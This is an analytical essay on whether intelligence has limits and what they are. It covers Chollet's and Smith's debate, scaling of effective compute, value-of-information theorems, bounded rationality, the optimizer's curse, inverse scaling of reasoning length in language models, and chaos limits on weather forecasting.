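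None of these figures measures the last of the three curves. Better prediction of code evidently helped with mathematics, where a proof is itself the goal. To learn whether it also helps a company make a profit or a government win a war, someone would have to measure profits or victories.

### Chollet's rounder ball

François Chollet's comparison of human intelligence to a nearly round ball depends on defining intelligence as the rate at which an agent turns what it has, such as experience, into ability. An agent can waste some of the information in its experience, but it can't extract more than is there, so the rate has an upper limit. In the March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet accepts that machines will have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but says people can get most of these advantages from "externalized cognitive tools", such as notebooks and computers.

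There is surely some limit to what an agent can learn from given information, but it is much less certain that people are near it. Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier, observing that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about math is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would just sound fairly smart when discussing where to get lunch. Perhaps nobody can be much better than that at choosing lunch, but this is an impression, and even if it is correct, it may only show that choosing lunch leaves little room for improvement.

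Even if people are close to the bound, the remaining gap may matter. "Nearly round" is a judgement on one scale, just as 99% accuracy is, and whether the last bit of roundness is marginal depends on what the ball is for. Smith mentions, while making a different point, that the German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. A bathroom mirror doesn't need to be that smooth, but the mirrors in chipmaking machines do.

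Smith's main reply is that AI could transform the economy even if Chollet is right. His first reason is that AI can be copied. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, whereas a company can run more AI agents by building more data centers. Genewein and colleagues add that a copy of an AI system can include everything the original has learned. Training another surgeon takes many years, but a trained program can be copied as quickly as a file. Copying is consistent with Chollet's claim about the conversion rate, since a thousand copies have the same rate as one, but it counts against concluding that machines could not achieve much more than people do.

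Speed and memory are harder to separate from intelligence. Smith gives the example of Zeiss, where no single employee knows how the company makes such good glass because each uses different small tricks, often without noticing them. An AI system could take in recordings of everyone's work and suggest many small improvements to test. Smith attributes this to handling a lot of data fast, not to raw intelligence. Chollet could reply that people with computers can handle the same data.

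That reply is weaker if the useful pattern is too diffuse for any person to grasp. Smith calls such patterns "cloud laws", and his best example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone being able to state the rules. A notebook can store a million facts, but its owner can think about only a few of them at once. A team has the same difficulty, because its members have to put what they notice into words before they can combine it. Smith says Chollet is wrong if much of the world works like this.

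Language shows that at least one important pattern of this kind exists. Smith suggests that economics, politics and turbulence may contain others, but he gives no evidence. Chollet could reply that language models are external tools too, since people built them. But then his claim would be about people together with AI, and it would no longer show that people could keep up with an AI that was not on their side.

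Part of the disagreement is over words. If intelligence means the ability to learn, reason, predict and plan, then having enough memory to find patterns nobody else can is a form of intelligence. Chollet counts it as a separate advantage. The label should matter little to people who worry about what an AI could achieve, because the AI would have the advantage under either definition.

### Limits on intelligence and limits per unit of resource

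A limit on how efficiently an agent can use resources does not by itself limit the total it can achieve. A car with the most efficient engine that physics allows can still go further with a bigger tank. Similarly, even if no agent could learn more from a given amount of data and computing than capable people do, an agent with a million times as much of both might be able to do far more.

Ord distinguishes limits on intelligence itself from limits on intelligence *per unit of resource*. The first kind would hold even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited hardware, which would still need experiments to learn some facts and could still lose a game if its opponent started with enough of an advantage. Because of the second kind, an agent that already had perfect hardware and software would need more matter and energy to become more intelligent. Ord notes that our solar system has only one of the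 galaxy's 200 billion stars and that spreading to the others would be slow.

Progress could stop long before either point. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may use its computing power far less efficiently than some method nobody has thought of. Training data may also lack the information that certain skills require. So a stall in AI progress would not show that intelligence had reached its limit, and an intelligence explosion could stop short of a perfectly rational machine.

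Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if large groups of AI systems count as one intelligence. They expect the outcome to depend on whether *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows fast enough to offset diminishing returns. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the combined effect of hardware improving 1.5-fold, investment growing 2.5-fold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient.

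Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one unit of ability. Returns to compute then diminish sharply, since each unit takes ten times as much compute as the last. But ability still rises steadily over time, by one unit a year, as long as effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. If investment stopped growing, improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, and ability would rise by about two thirds of a unit a year.

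A person's brain can't grow tenfold, so someone who already uses theirs nearly as well as possible has little room left to improve alone. The owner of an equally efficient AI system can still buy more computers.

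## When more information and more thinking are worth having

I. J. Good, who predicted the intelligence explosion, also gave the best argument for the most modest version of the claim, that more intelligence never hurts. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), he proved that free information, which takes no money, time or opportunity to get, never lowers the expected utility of a lone ideal reasoner. The gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing is called the *value of information*, so for this reasoner the value of free information can be zero but never negative. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had found a proof much earlier, but it was published only in 1990, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

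### Good's proof

Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts and can first make an observation. In the formula below, *a* is an act, *e* is a possible result of the observation, *P(e)* is the probability of that result, and *EU(a | e)* is the expected utility of the act given that result.

$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a\mid e)\;\le\;\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e)$$

The left side is the value of choosing now, when the agent must pick one act to cover every possible result. The right side is the value of looking first, when the agent can pick the best act for each result. For any result, the best act is at least as good as the single act, so looking first is at least as good on average. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize people's total income and can either apply one tax regime to the United States or give each state the regime that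 suits it best. Fifty tailored regimes can't do worse than the best uniform one, because the government could give every state that same uniform regime.

### A gamble with a tip

Suppose a gamble wins 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise, while declining it yields 0. Its expected utility is 60 − 40 = 20, so an agent with no further information should take it. Suppose the agent can also get a free tip about the outcome, which is right with probability *q* both when the gamble will win and when it will lose.

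If *q* is 0.8, there is a 48% chance of a favorable tip and a win, and an 8% chance of a favorable tip and a loss. There is a 12% chance of an unfavorable tip and a win, and a 32% chance of an unfavorable tip and a loss. So the agent should take the gamble after a favorable tip and decline it after an unfavorable one. That policy has an expected utility of 48 − 8 = 40, so the tip is worth 20.

If *q* is only 0.55, an unfavorable tip lowers the chance of winning from 60% to about 55%. The gamble is still worth taking, so the agent takes it regardless of the tip, and the tip is worth nothing. The tip changes the agent's decision only when *q* exceeds 0.6, and it is then worth 100*q* − 60.

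| Probability that the tip is right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the tip | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Information that changes no choice is worthless, however accurate it is. The example also shows that returns can rise before they level off. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 gains nothing, each further step of 0.1 gains 10, and the gains stop at 1 because the agent has nothing left to learn. Someone who gets a little better at reading the evidence and sees no benefit may need to improve further before the benefits start, rather than having reached the limit.

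The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information is often worth nothing in this way. They noted that this result depends on how one measures the amount of information. Suppose the agent has an alarm instead of the tip. The alarm never sounds before a win, and it sounds before one loss in twenty. By one standard measure, the average reduction in uncertainty, the alarm gives slightly less information (0.027 bits) than a tip that is right 60% of the time (0.028 bits). Yet that tip is worth nothing, while the alarm is worth 2 because the agent avoids a sure loss whenever it sounds.

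Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, proved that if an agent always gets the most useful information of a given amount, each additional unit is worth no more than the last, and even a small initial amount has some value. If the agent instead gets the least useful information of that amount, a small initial amount is almost always worthless. So part of the benefit of intelligence may come from knowing what to find out.

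### Comparing sources of information

Suppose a messenger passes on the tip but reverses it one time in six. A tip that was right 80% of the time is then right only 70% of the time. Economists call the degraded version a *garbling* of the original, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) includes a general version of this example as an exercise. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source gives at least as high an expected payoff as a second in *every* decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first, as stated in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024).

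Good's theorem follows as a special case. A messenger who ignores the tip and reports something at random garbles it completely and leaves the agent no better informed than before. Any source can be garbled this way, so every source is at least as good as no information.

Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of information sources unranked, though, because which one is more useful depends on the decision. The alarm is better than the 60% tip for the gamble above. But someone who has to guess the outcome of a gamble with an even chance of winning will be right 60% of the time with the tip and only 52.5% with the alarm.

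### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes, as Bostrom noted of such models, that the agent doesn't care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a plot summary first would be free, but it would reveal the villain and spoil the better book.

The guarantee also assumes that gathering information does not change the facts on which success depends. This assumption can be false when other people respond to what the agent knows, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee then no longer holds.

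The agent must also revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule, then choose the best act, and know in advance that it will do both. Someone who expects to panic at bad news, or to believe whichever salesman they heard last, may be right to avoid new information.

A less obvious assumption is that the agent can always tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow question this with an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance is reliable only to within one position. The agent can buy a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the number is odd, or the same bet on even. Without looking, it should buy neither. But if the hand points at 53, an agent that glances at the clock knows only that the number is 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so it bets on even and loses. It would lose in the same way at every other position.

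This example is controversial. An agent that knew exactly which three positions its glance had left open could work out that the hand was on the middle one. An agent that thought the middle position much likelier than its neighbors would also win. Ahmed and Salow reply that it is at least not obvious that people can always tell what their evidence is, as the theorem requires.

The theorem's most important assumption in practice is probably that expected utility is calculated from the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent believes the tip is right 80% of the time, but it is no better than a coin toss. By following it, the agent turns down a good gamble half the time, and its true expected utility falls from 20 to 10. Wrong probabilities can also ruin AIXI's performance.

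### When thinking has a price

Good's ideal reasoner immediately sees every consequence of what it knows, but real agents have limited time, memory and computing power to work them out. Choosing well within those limits is called *bounded rationality*. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people with limited time decide what would be good enough, look at options one by one, and take the first that qualifies, rather than comparing every option. He later named this *satisficing*.

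One of Simon's examples was a person selling a house. Suppose offers are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and waiting for each one costs 2. A seller who takes the first offer gets 50 on average, or 48 after the cost. A seller who holds out for at least 98 gets about 99, but has to wait for about 50 offers, which cost 100, for a net loss of 1. The best policy is to accept the first offer of at least 80. That takes about five offers, which cost 10, and brings in about 90, for a net gain of 80.

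Simon's seller would not need to calculate this. In Simon's account, people raise their standard when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are not. The calculation also depends on how the offers are distributed, which real sellers usually don't know.

The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the problem into a rule in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each piece of thinking as an action, with its own benefits and costs:

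$$\text{value of a computation}=E[U(a_{\text{after}})]-E[U(a_{\text{now}})]-\text{cost}$$

Here *a*<sub>now</sub> is the act that currently looks best, and *a*<sub>after</sub> is the act that will look best after the computation. The agent should keep doing the most valuable computation available until none has positive value, and then act. A chess player with only one legal move should play it immediately, because thinking could not change the choice. Choosing between two almost equally good moves isn't worth much thought either, because a mistake would hardly matter. And some problems are so hard that no practical amount of computing would solve them.

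The rule applies to language models, many of which have a setting for how much they write while working on a problem. Anthropic's *Effort* page describes this setting as a tradeoff between thoroughness and the number of tokens. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of AI agents on 180 spatial tasks, raising the setting for Claude Opus 5 from low to maximum increased its success rate from 35.0% to 50.6% and its cost from \$10.47 to \$19.21 per task. The extra thinking is therefore worth buying if a completed task is worth more than about \$56. The returns also diminished, with each added percentage point taking about 6,400 extra tokens between low and medium and about 17,200 between high and maximum.

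An agent can't apply the rule exactly, because working out the value of a thought also takes thinking. Russell and Wefald therefore used approximations, such as judging each computation as if the agent had to act right after it. This saves effort but can make the agent stop too soon. In the gamble above, one tip that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, but two independent tips of that quality are worth 4.8 together, because the agent should decline when both are unfavorable. An agent that considers only one tip at a time will never ask for the first.

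### How simple rules can beat elaborate ones

An elaborate method can do worse than a simple one even when thinking is free. Statisticians explain this by splitting a method's average squared error into parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{irreducible error}$$

*Bias* is how far the method's average answer is from the truth. *Variance* is how much its answers scatter across different samples of data. *Irreducible error* comes from chance and remains however well anyone uses the available information.

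Suppose the true value of something is 6. A crude rule always gives 5, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0. A sophisticated method is right on average, but with the little data available its answers have a variance of 4. The crude rule's mean squared error is a quarter of the sophisticated method's. With four times as much data, the sophisticated method's variance falls to 1 and the two are equally accurate. With even more data, the sophisticated method is more accurate.

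The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested a rule called *take-the-best* on questions such as which of two cities has more people. The rule looks at the most reliable clue that distinguishes the two cities and ignores the rest. Across 20 sets of real data, multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, got 77% of comparisons right on the data used to fit it, and take-the-best got 75%. But on new data, regression got 68% right and take-the-best got 71%.

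The best-known example comes from finance. Investors can use the economist Harry Markowitz's method to calculate how to divide their money among assets. They first have to estimate each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how closely each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets that means 350 estimates, while an investor who puts an equal share into each asset needs none.

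In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal shares with 14 versions of the calculated approach on seven sets of market data. None of the 14 was consistently better. In simulations based on the US stock market, the standard calculation needed about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

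Several economists replied that the comparison was unfair to calculation. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (*In Defense of Optimization*, 2010) blamed the results on estimating future returns from only five or ten years of data. They found that calculated portfolios usually beat equal shares when based on longer records, or even on simple but plausible guesses about returns. Kirby and Ostdiek (*It's All in the Timing*, 2012) argued that the study's design had given the calculated portfolios extreme target returns, and proposed simpler calculations that beat equal shares even after trading costs. Tu and Zhou (*Markowitz Meets Talmud*, 2011) combined equal shares with calculated portfolios, and the mixtures beat equal shares in most of their tests.

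So the finding shows that an investor who treats rough estimates as exact can do worse than one who ignores them, not that ignorance is better than knowledge. An investor who knew how rough the estimates were could do at least as well as either, because equal shares would remain an option. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*, which showed that rules like take-the-best are equivalent to statistical methods with extremely strong prior assumptions. Methods with moderately strong assumptions did best, which suggests that people should give weak clues less weight rather than ignore them.

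### The optimizer's curse

Searching through more options can also mislead an agent that takes its estimates at face value. Suppose all the options are really worth 0, and each estimate is unbiased but has some random error. The option that looks best is then usually one with a large error in its favor.

| Options compared | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for the best-looking option | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

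James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper. If the agent has to pick one of these options, the curse only leads to disappointment, since they are all equally good. It does harm when the agent compares them with something else, such as a safe option worth 1, which it should always take. An agent that has looked at only one risky option will usually take the safe one, but an agent that has looked at 1,000 will almost always choose a worthless risky option instead.

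The remedy is to move each estimate towards what the agent expected before it looked. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{corrected estimate}=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\,x+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\,\mu$$

where *x* is the raw estimate, *μ* is the average value of options of this kind, *σ*<sub>v</sub> is the standard deviation of their true values, and *σ*<sub>e</sub> is that of the errors. When all the options are equally good, *σ*<sub>v</sub> is 0 and every estimate moves all the way back to *μ*. The agent then takes the safe option.

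If the options do differ, searching is useful again. Suppose their true values average 0 and also have a standard deviation of 1. The corrected estimate is then half the raw one. On average, the best-looking of 10 options has a raw estimate of about 2.2 and a true value of about 1.1. For the best-looking of 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. An agent that corrects its estimates gains from the wider search and, on average, is not disappointed.

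Shrinking estimates toward the average does not change their order when they are all equally reliable, but it can when some are noisier than others. If the true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks only to 1. The option with the lower original estimate is therefore the better choice.

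Sometimes a stricter standard lowers the quality of what gets through. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* describes an editor whose referees grade most papers correctly but overrate one in ten by two grades and underrate another one in ten by two grades. If the editor publishes only papers rated A or better, their average true quality is close to B+. If the editor also accepts papers rated A−, the average rises to A−. Excellent papers are so rare that many of the top ratings go to ordinary papers whose referees were too generous.

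The correction depends on knowing roughly how good the options are in general and how large the errors are. An agent that is wrong about either can correct too little or too much. The correction also adds no information, so it can't show which of two equally promising options is better.

### Language models that think too long

Models that reason before answering usually do better when they reason at greater length, but Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which they did worse (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025). The researchers asked models questions such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning. When it reasoned at length, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on questions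 with irrelevant mathematics and to about 80% on those with code. It tended to identify the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant details.

In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best clue. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing the model a few examples of other students and their grades mostly fixed this. Longer reasoning didn't always hurt performance. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, OpenAI's o3 did better with more of it on the questions with code. All the models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic tests.

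Some of the evidence compares long and short answers that a model gave to the same question without any instruction about length. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. This is weaker evidence that more thinking caused the errors, because an already confused model may write more. Experiments that set the amount of reasoning avoid that problem, and Claude Opus 4 still did worse in them when it reasoned more.

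In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) stopped two older open models at different points and recorded their answers to 60 competition mathematics problems. The accuracy of the better model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, rose from 28.2% after 500 tokens to 55.8% after 12,000, then fell to 54.9% after 16,000. The rise is much clearer than the fall, which amounts to less than one problem out of 60. But the models abandoned some correct answers. One model correctly counted 220 arrangements, decided to double-check, and changed its answer to 198.

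*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports larger losses for six open models, whose accuracy at the end of reasoning was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak during reasoning. Some of this gap may be due to the optimizer's curse, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

Longer reasoning also goes with less consistent answers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models each task at least 30 times and split the models' errors into bias (consistent mistakes) and variance (mistakes that differ between attempts). Variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned for longer, on both science questions and programming tasks. This was true even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate.

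Yet when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model but one. So inconsistency seems to be more a sign that a task is hard for the model than a result of longer reasoning. Averaging several attempts also helped, since variance falls in proportion to the number of attempts. Averaging works for answering questions but not for actions an agent can't undo.

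Tests of newer models in the second half of 2026 give mixed results. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) had models measure a material's thermal properties with a simulator that sometimes left out real physics. For each property, a model had to give a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value. *CaveBench* (2026) asks models to reason about physical apparatus from images, and *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests vision, including counting. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) measures how often models' grades for proofs agree with reference grades, and *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests judgment in long research and engineering tasks. The table gives the share of ranges that contained the true value for *SciResearch-Eval*, the rate of agreement for the proofs, and the share of correct answers for the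 other three.

| Test | Model | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weston and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 97% |
| *CaveBench* | Sol | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| *An Exam for Active Observers* | GPT-5.5 | 2.4% | 10.6% |
| *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| *The Tasteful Agent* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 56.0% |
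| *CaveBench* | Gemini | 15.5% | 8.0% |

Gemini's score on *CaveBench* fell substantially, from 31 right answers out of 200 to 16. *PointerBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find the right place on a computer screen, also shows a small but clear loss. Out of 1,500 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a low level of reasoning corrected 22 and made 49 wrong, compared with no reasoning. Its accuracy recovered at the medium level. So the problem has not disappeared, but in these tests thinking longer more often helped or made no difference. None of them repeats the questions about apples and oranges, so it is unclear whether the irrelevant details in those questions would still distract the newest models.

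More thinking sometimes made little difference because something else was missing. On the vision test, spending 31 times as much per question did not make Claude Fable 5 more accurate. *An Exam for Active Observers* attributes this to models failing to extract the right evidence from the image, which further reasoning can't supply.

In Weston and colleagues' experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly worse at its maximum reasoning setting than at its default, possibly because 60 of its 66 runs reached the token limit. More reasoning did not detectably improve the main score for three older or smaller models.

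A system that thinks longer is also not necessarily more intelligent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that the best length is shorter for more capable models. In Weston and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 47,000 tokens per task to do roughly as well as GPT-6 Astra did with 3,300. Astra often heated the sample gently, so the faulty simulator was accurate enough to trust, while Opus mostly worked out afterwards which of its measurements to believe.

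## Chaotic systems, the limits of prediction and the possibility of control

More thinking can't make up for missing information. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so what an agent knows about the present soon stops helping it predict the future. But an agent that can keep observing and correcting the system may not need to predict far ahead.

### How fast errors grow

Suppose two copies of a chaotic system start a tiny distance *d*₀ apart. After a time *t*, the distance between them is about

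$$d(t)\approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

The number λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, which is positive in a chaotic system. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the *Lyapunov time*, the time a small difference takes to become about 2.7 times as large.

Now let one copy be the real system and the other a forecaster's picture of it. The starting distance is then the measurement error, *ε*, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *δ*, the most the forecaster can tolerate. Setting *εe*<sup>λ*T*</sup> equal to *δ* and solving for *T* gives the forecast horizon, which Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, writes in almost the same form:

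$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

For example, suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every day, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 5 degrees.

| Starting error (degrees) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast horizon (days) | 5.6 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 15.6 |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same 3.3 days to the forecast horizon, a pattern Heninger and Johnson call logarithmic returns. Better reasoning can reduce *ε* by improving the instruments or the forecasting model, but the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. Reasoning can't change λ, which is a property of the system.

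Even so, steady progress is possible if the improvements are themselves exponential. *How valuable are long-run predictions?* (2021), a research summary from the American Economic Association, reports that five-day weather forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, a gain of about one day per decade. Heninger and Johnson guess that forecasts have improved steadily because computing power grew exponentially while the problem got exponentially harder.

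Whether chaos matters for a plan depends on the Lyapunov time. The planets, which inspired Laplace's idea of perfect prediction, move chaotically, but the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that their Lyapunov time is about five million years. AI Impacts thinks the slow churning of rock inside the Earth may be chaotic too, with a Lyapunov time of probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos there hardly limits forecasts on a human timescale. Chaos in networks of neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second, which may make some human behavior unpredictable.

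The Lyapunov exponent is also only an average, and errors grow faster from some starting states than from others. *On the state-dependent predictability horizon in dynamical and AI forecasts* (Berner, Jaye and colleagues, 2026) describes "windows of opportunity" when the state of the atmosphere makes skillful forecasts possible weeks ahead. A better forecaster might be better at recognizing these windows.

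Averages and probabilities can often still be predicted after a chaotic system's exact state no longer can. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next spring, but historical records give a good estimate of the chance, and an insurer may need nothing more. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could make this kind of prediction better than people can. They add that in some systems the probabilities themselves change chaotically, so even statistical forecasts fail.

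### The pinball calculation

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works out the limit for a simplified game. Three round disks stand near the top of a flat table. Each has a radius *R* of 2 centimeters, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 centimeters. The ball bounces between them without friction or loss of speed, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible.

Imagine two balls traveling side by side, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R* (in radians). A bounce doubles that difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least

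$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d=\frac{2\times5}{2}\,d=5d$$

apart. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a meter, it reaches 2.4 centimeters after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one ball hit the next disk in the center, the other would miss it.

Much greater precision lets a player track the ball for only a few more bounces, as the formula predicts. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter loses track of it after about four bounces. Placing it to within a thousandth of a millimeter raises that to about seven. Measuring a thousand times more precisely always adds about four bounces, because 5 to the power 4.3 is about 1,000.

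Heninger concludes that nobody could predict more than 12 bounces, because the quantum uncertainty principle rules out precision finer than an atom. If the player fixes the ball's position more exactly, its speed and direction become less certain. But this effect is weaker for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at one meter per second, the quantum limit is about 22 bounces by a rough calculation, although the constant vibration of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably spoil the prediction sooner. The exact number hardly affects the argument, because even a starting error ten million times smaller than an atom would make only about ten more bounces predictable.

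### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The atmosphere may have a stricter limit on prediction than the pinball table. In the pinball formula, a small enough starting error would allow a forecast of any number of bounces. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that no improvement in measurement could extend weather forecasts beyond a certain limit. Small features of the weather change faster than large ones, so errors in them also grow faster and then spread to larger features.

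Suppose, as an invented example, that measuring features half as large adds two days to a weather forecast. Halving the size again adds only one day, because errors in the smaller features grow twice as fast, and the next halving adds half a day. Repeating this can never add more than four days in total. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in two models that calculate the weather from the laws of physics. The smallest starting differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so each further reduction in their size helped less. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which errors of every size grow at the same rate.

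The usual estimate of the limit on weather prediction is about two weeks. In their talk *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*, Hakim, Vonich and Snyder (2025) call it "the predictability speed of light" and say that researchers have confirmed it repeatedly since Lorenz.

Two of the speakers later challenged it. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the figure to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early computer model took five days to double. Later estimates are a little higher. One study found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend skillful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Others put the limit at 17 days there and more than 20 days in the tropics.

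### Hindcasts that last a month

Vonich and Hakim's study, which first appeared in 2025, used GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on records of past weather. The model takes in the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as input for the next step.

Vonich and Hakim began with the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere at some moment in 2020. They ran GraphCast from it and compared the results with the weather that followed. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the total error. They changed all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduced the error, then ran the model again and repeated this many times. They tried to match only two days of weather at first, then lengthened the period three days at a time.

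For 732 starting times, this reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%, and by 77% in the worst case. They could not usefully fit more than 14 days using numbers with about seven significant digits, because longer periods needed finer adjustments. For 61 of the starting times, they switched to numbers with about 16 digits and fitted 32 days. These runs had detectable skill for 33 days and met a common standard for useful forecasts for 27.5 days.

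All of these runs were *hindcasts*, predictions of weather that had already happened. To find the right starting state for a 32-day forecast, Vonich and Hakim needed to know the weather on all 32 days, which a real forecaster does not. Most of the correction was also specific to the day, so adding only the average correction to each starting state reduced the error by just 1% to 2%. They say they have no way to find the best starting states in real time.

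The hindcasts could still show that the atmosphere is predictable a month ahead with good enough measurements. The average corrections were no larger than typical errors in reconstructions of the atmosphere, so the adjusted starting states might have been close to the truth. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave them to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. If the corrections had simply made the starting states more accurate, they should have helped both models. They helped Pangu-Weather most at four days, when they reduced its error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

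This suggests that much of each correction made up for GraphCast's own faults, and that part would not help a different model. The comparison somewhat understates the corrections' value, because Pangu-Weather uses only part of the information in GraphCast's starting state. Even so, an accurate picture of the atmosphere should give a result far from 21%.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), makes the month-long limit look more doubtful. They left the starting states unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day stretch of weather. This reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting states. A good fit therefore does not show whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

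In another test, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The reduction in GraphCast's error in one measure of air pressure fell from 79% to 31%, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. Giving GraphCast a separate adjustment for each day produced the closest fit, but may also have fitted chance details. Vonich and Hakim now say this makes it less certain that their 30-day result showed a longer natural limit on prediction.

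### What AI weather models leave out

There is another reason to doubt that GraphCast's month of predictability applies to the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim found that GraphCast is chaotic, with errors that double about every day, but that it lacks the initial burst of error growth at small scales. They argue that this may not be a defect. Their hindcasts tracked real weather, so perhaps small errors have little effect on large weather systems.

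Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead attribute the missing butterfly effect in AI models to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest parts of the weather. To test this, they used a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, learned a system in which errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the original. It predicted the slow variables about seven times more accurately than a network trained on the full data.

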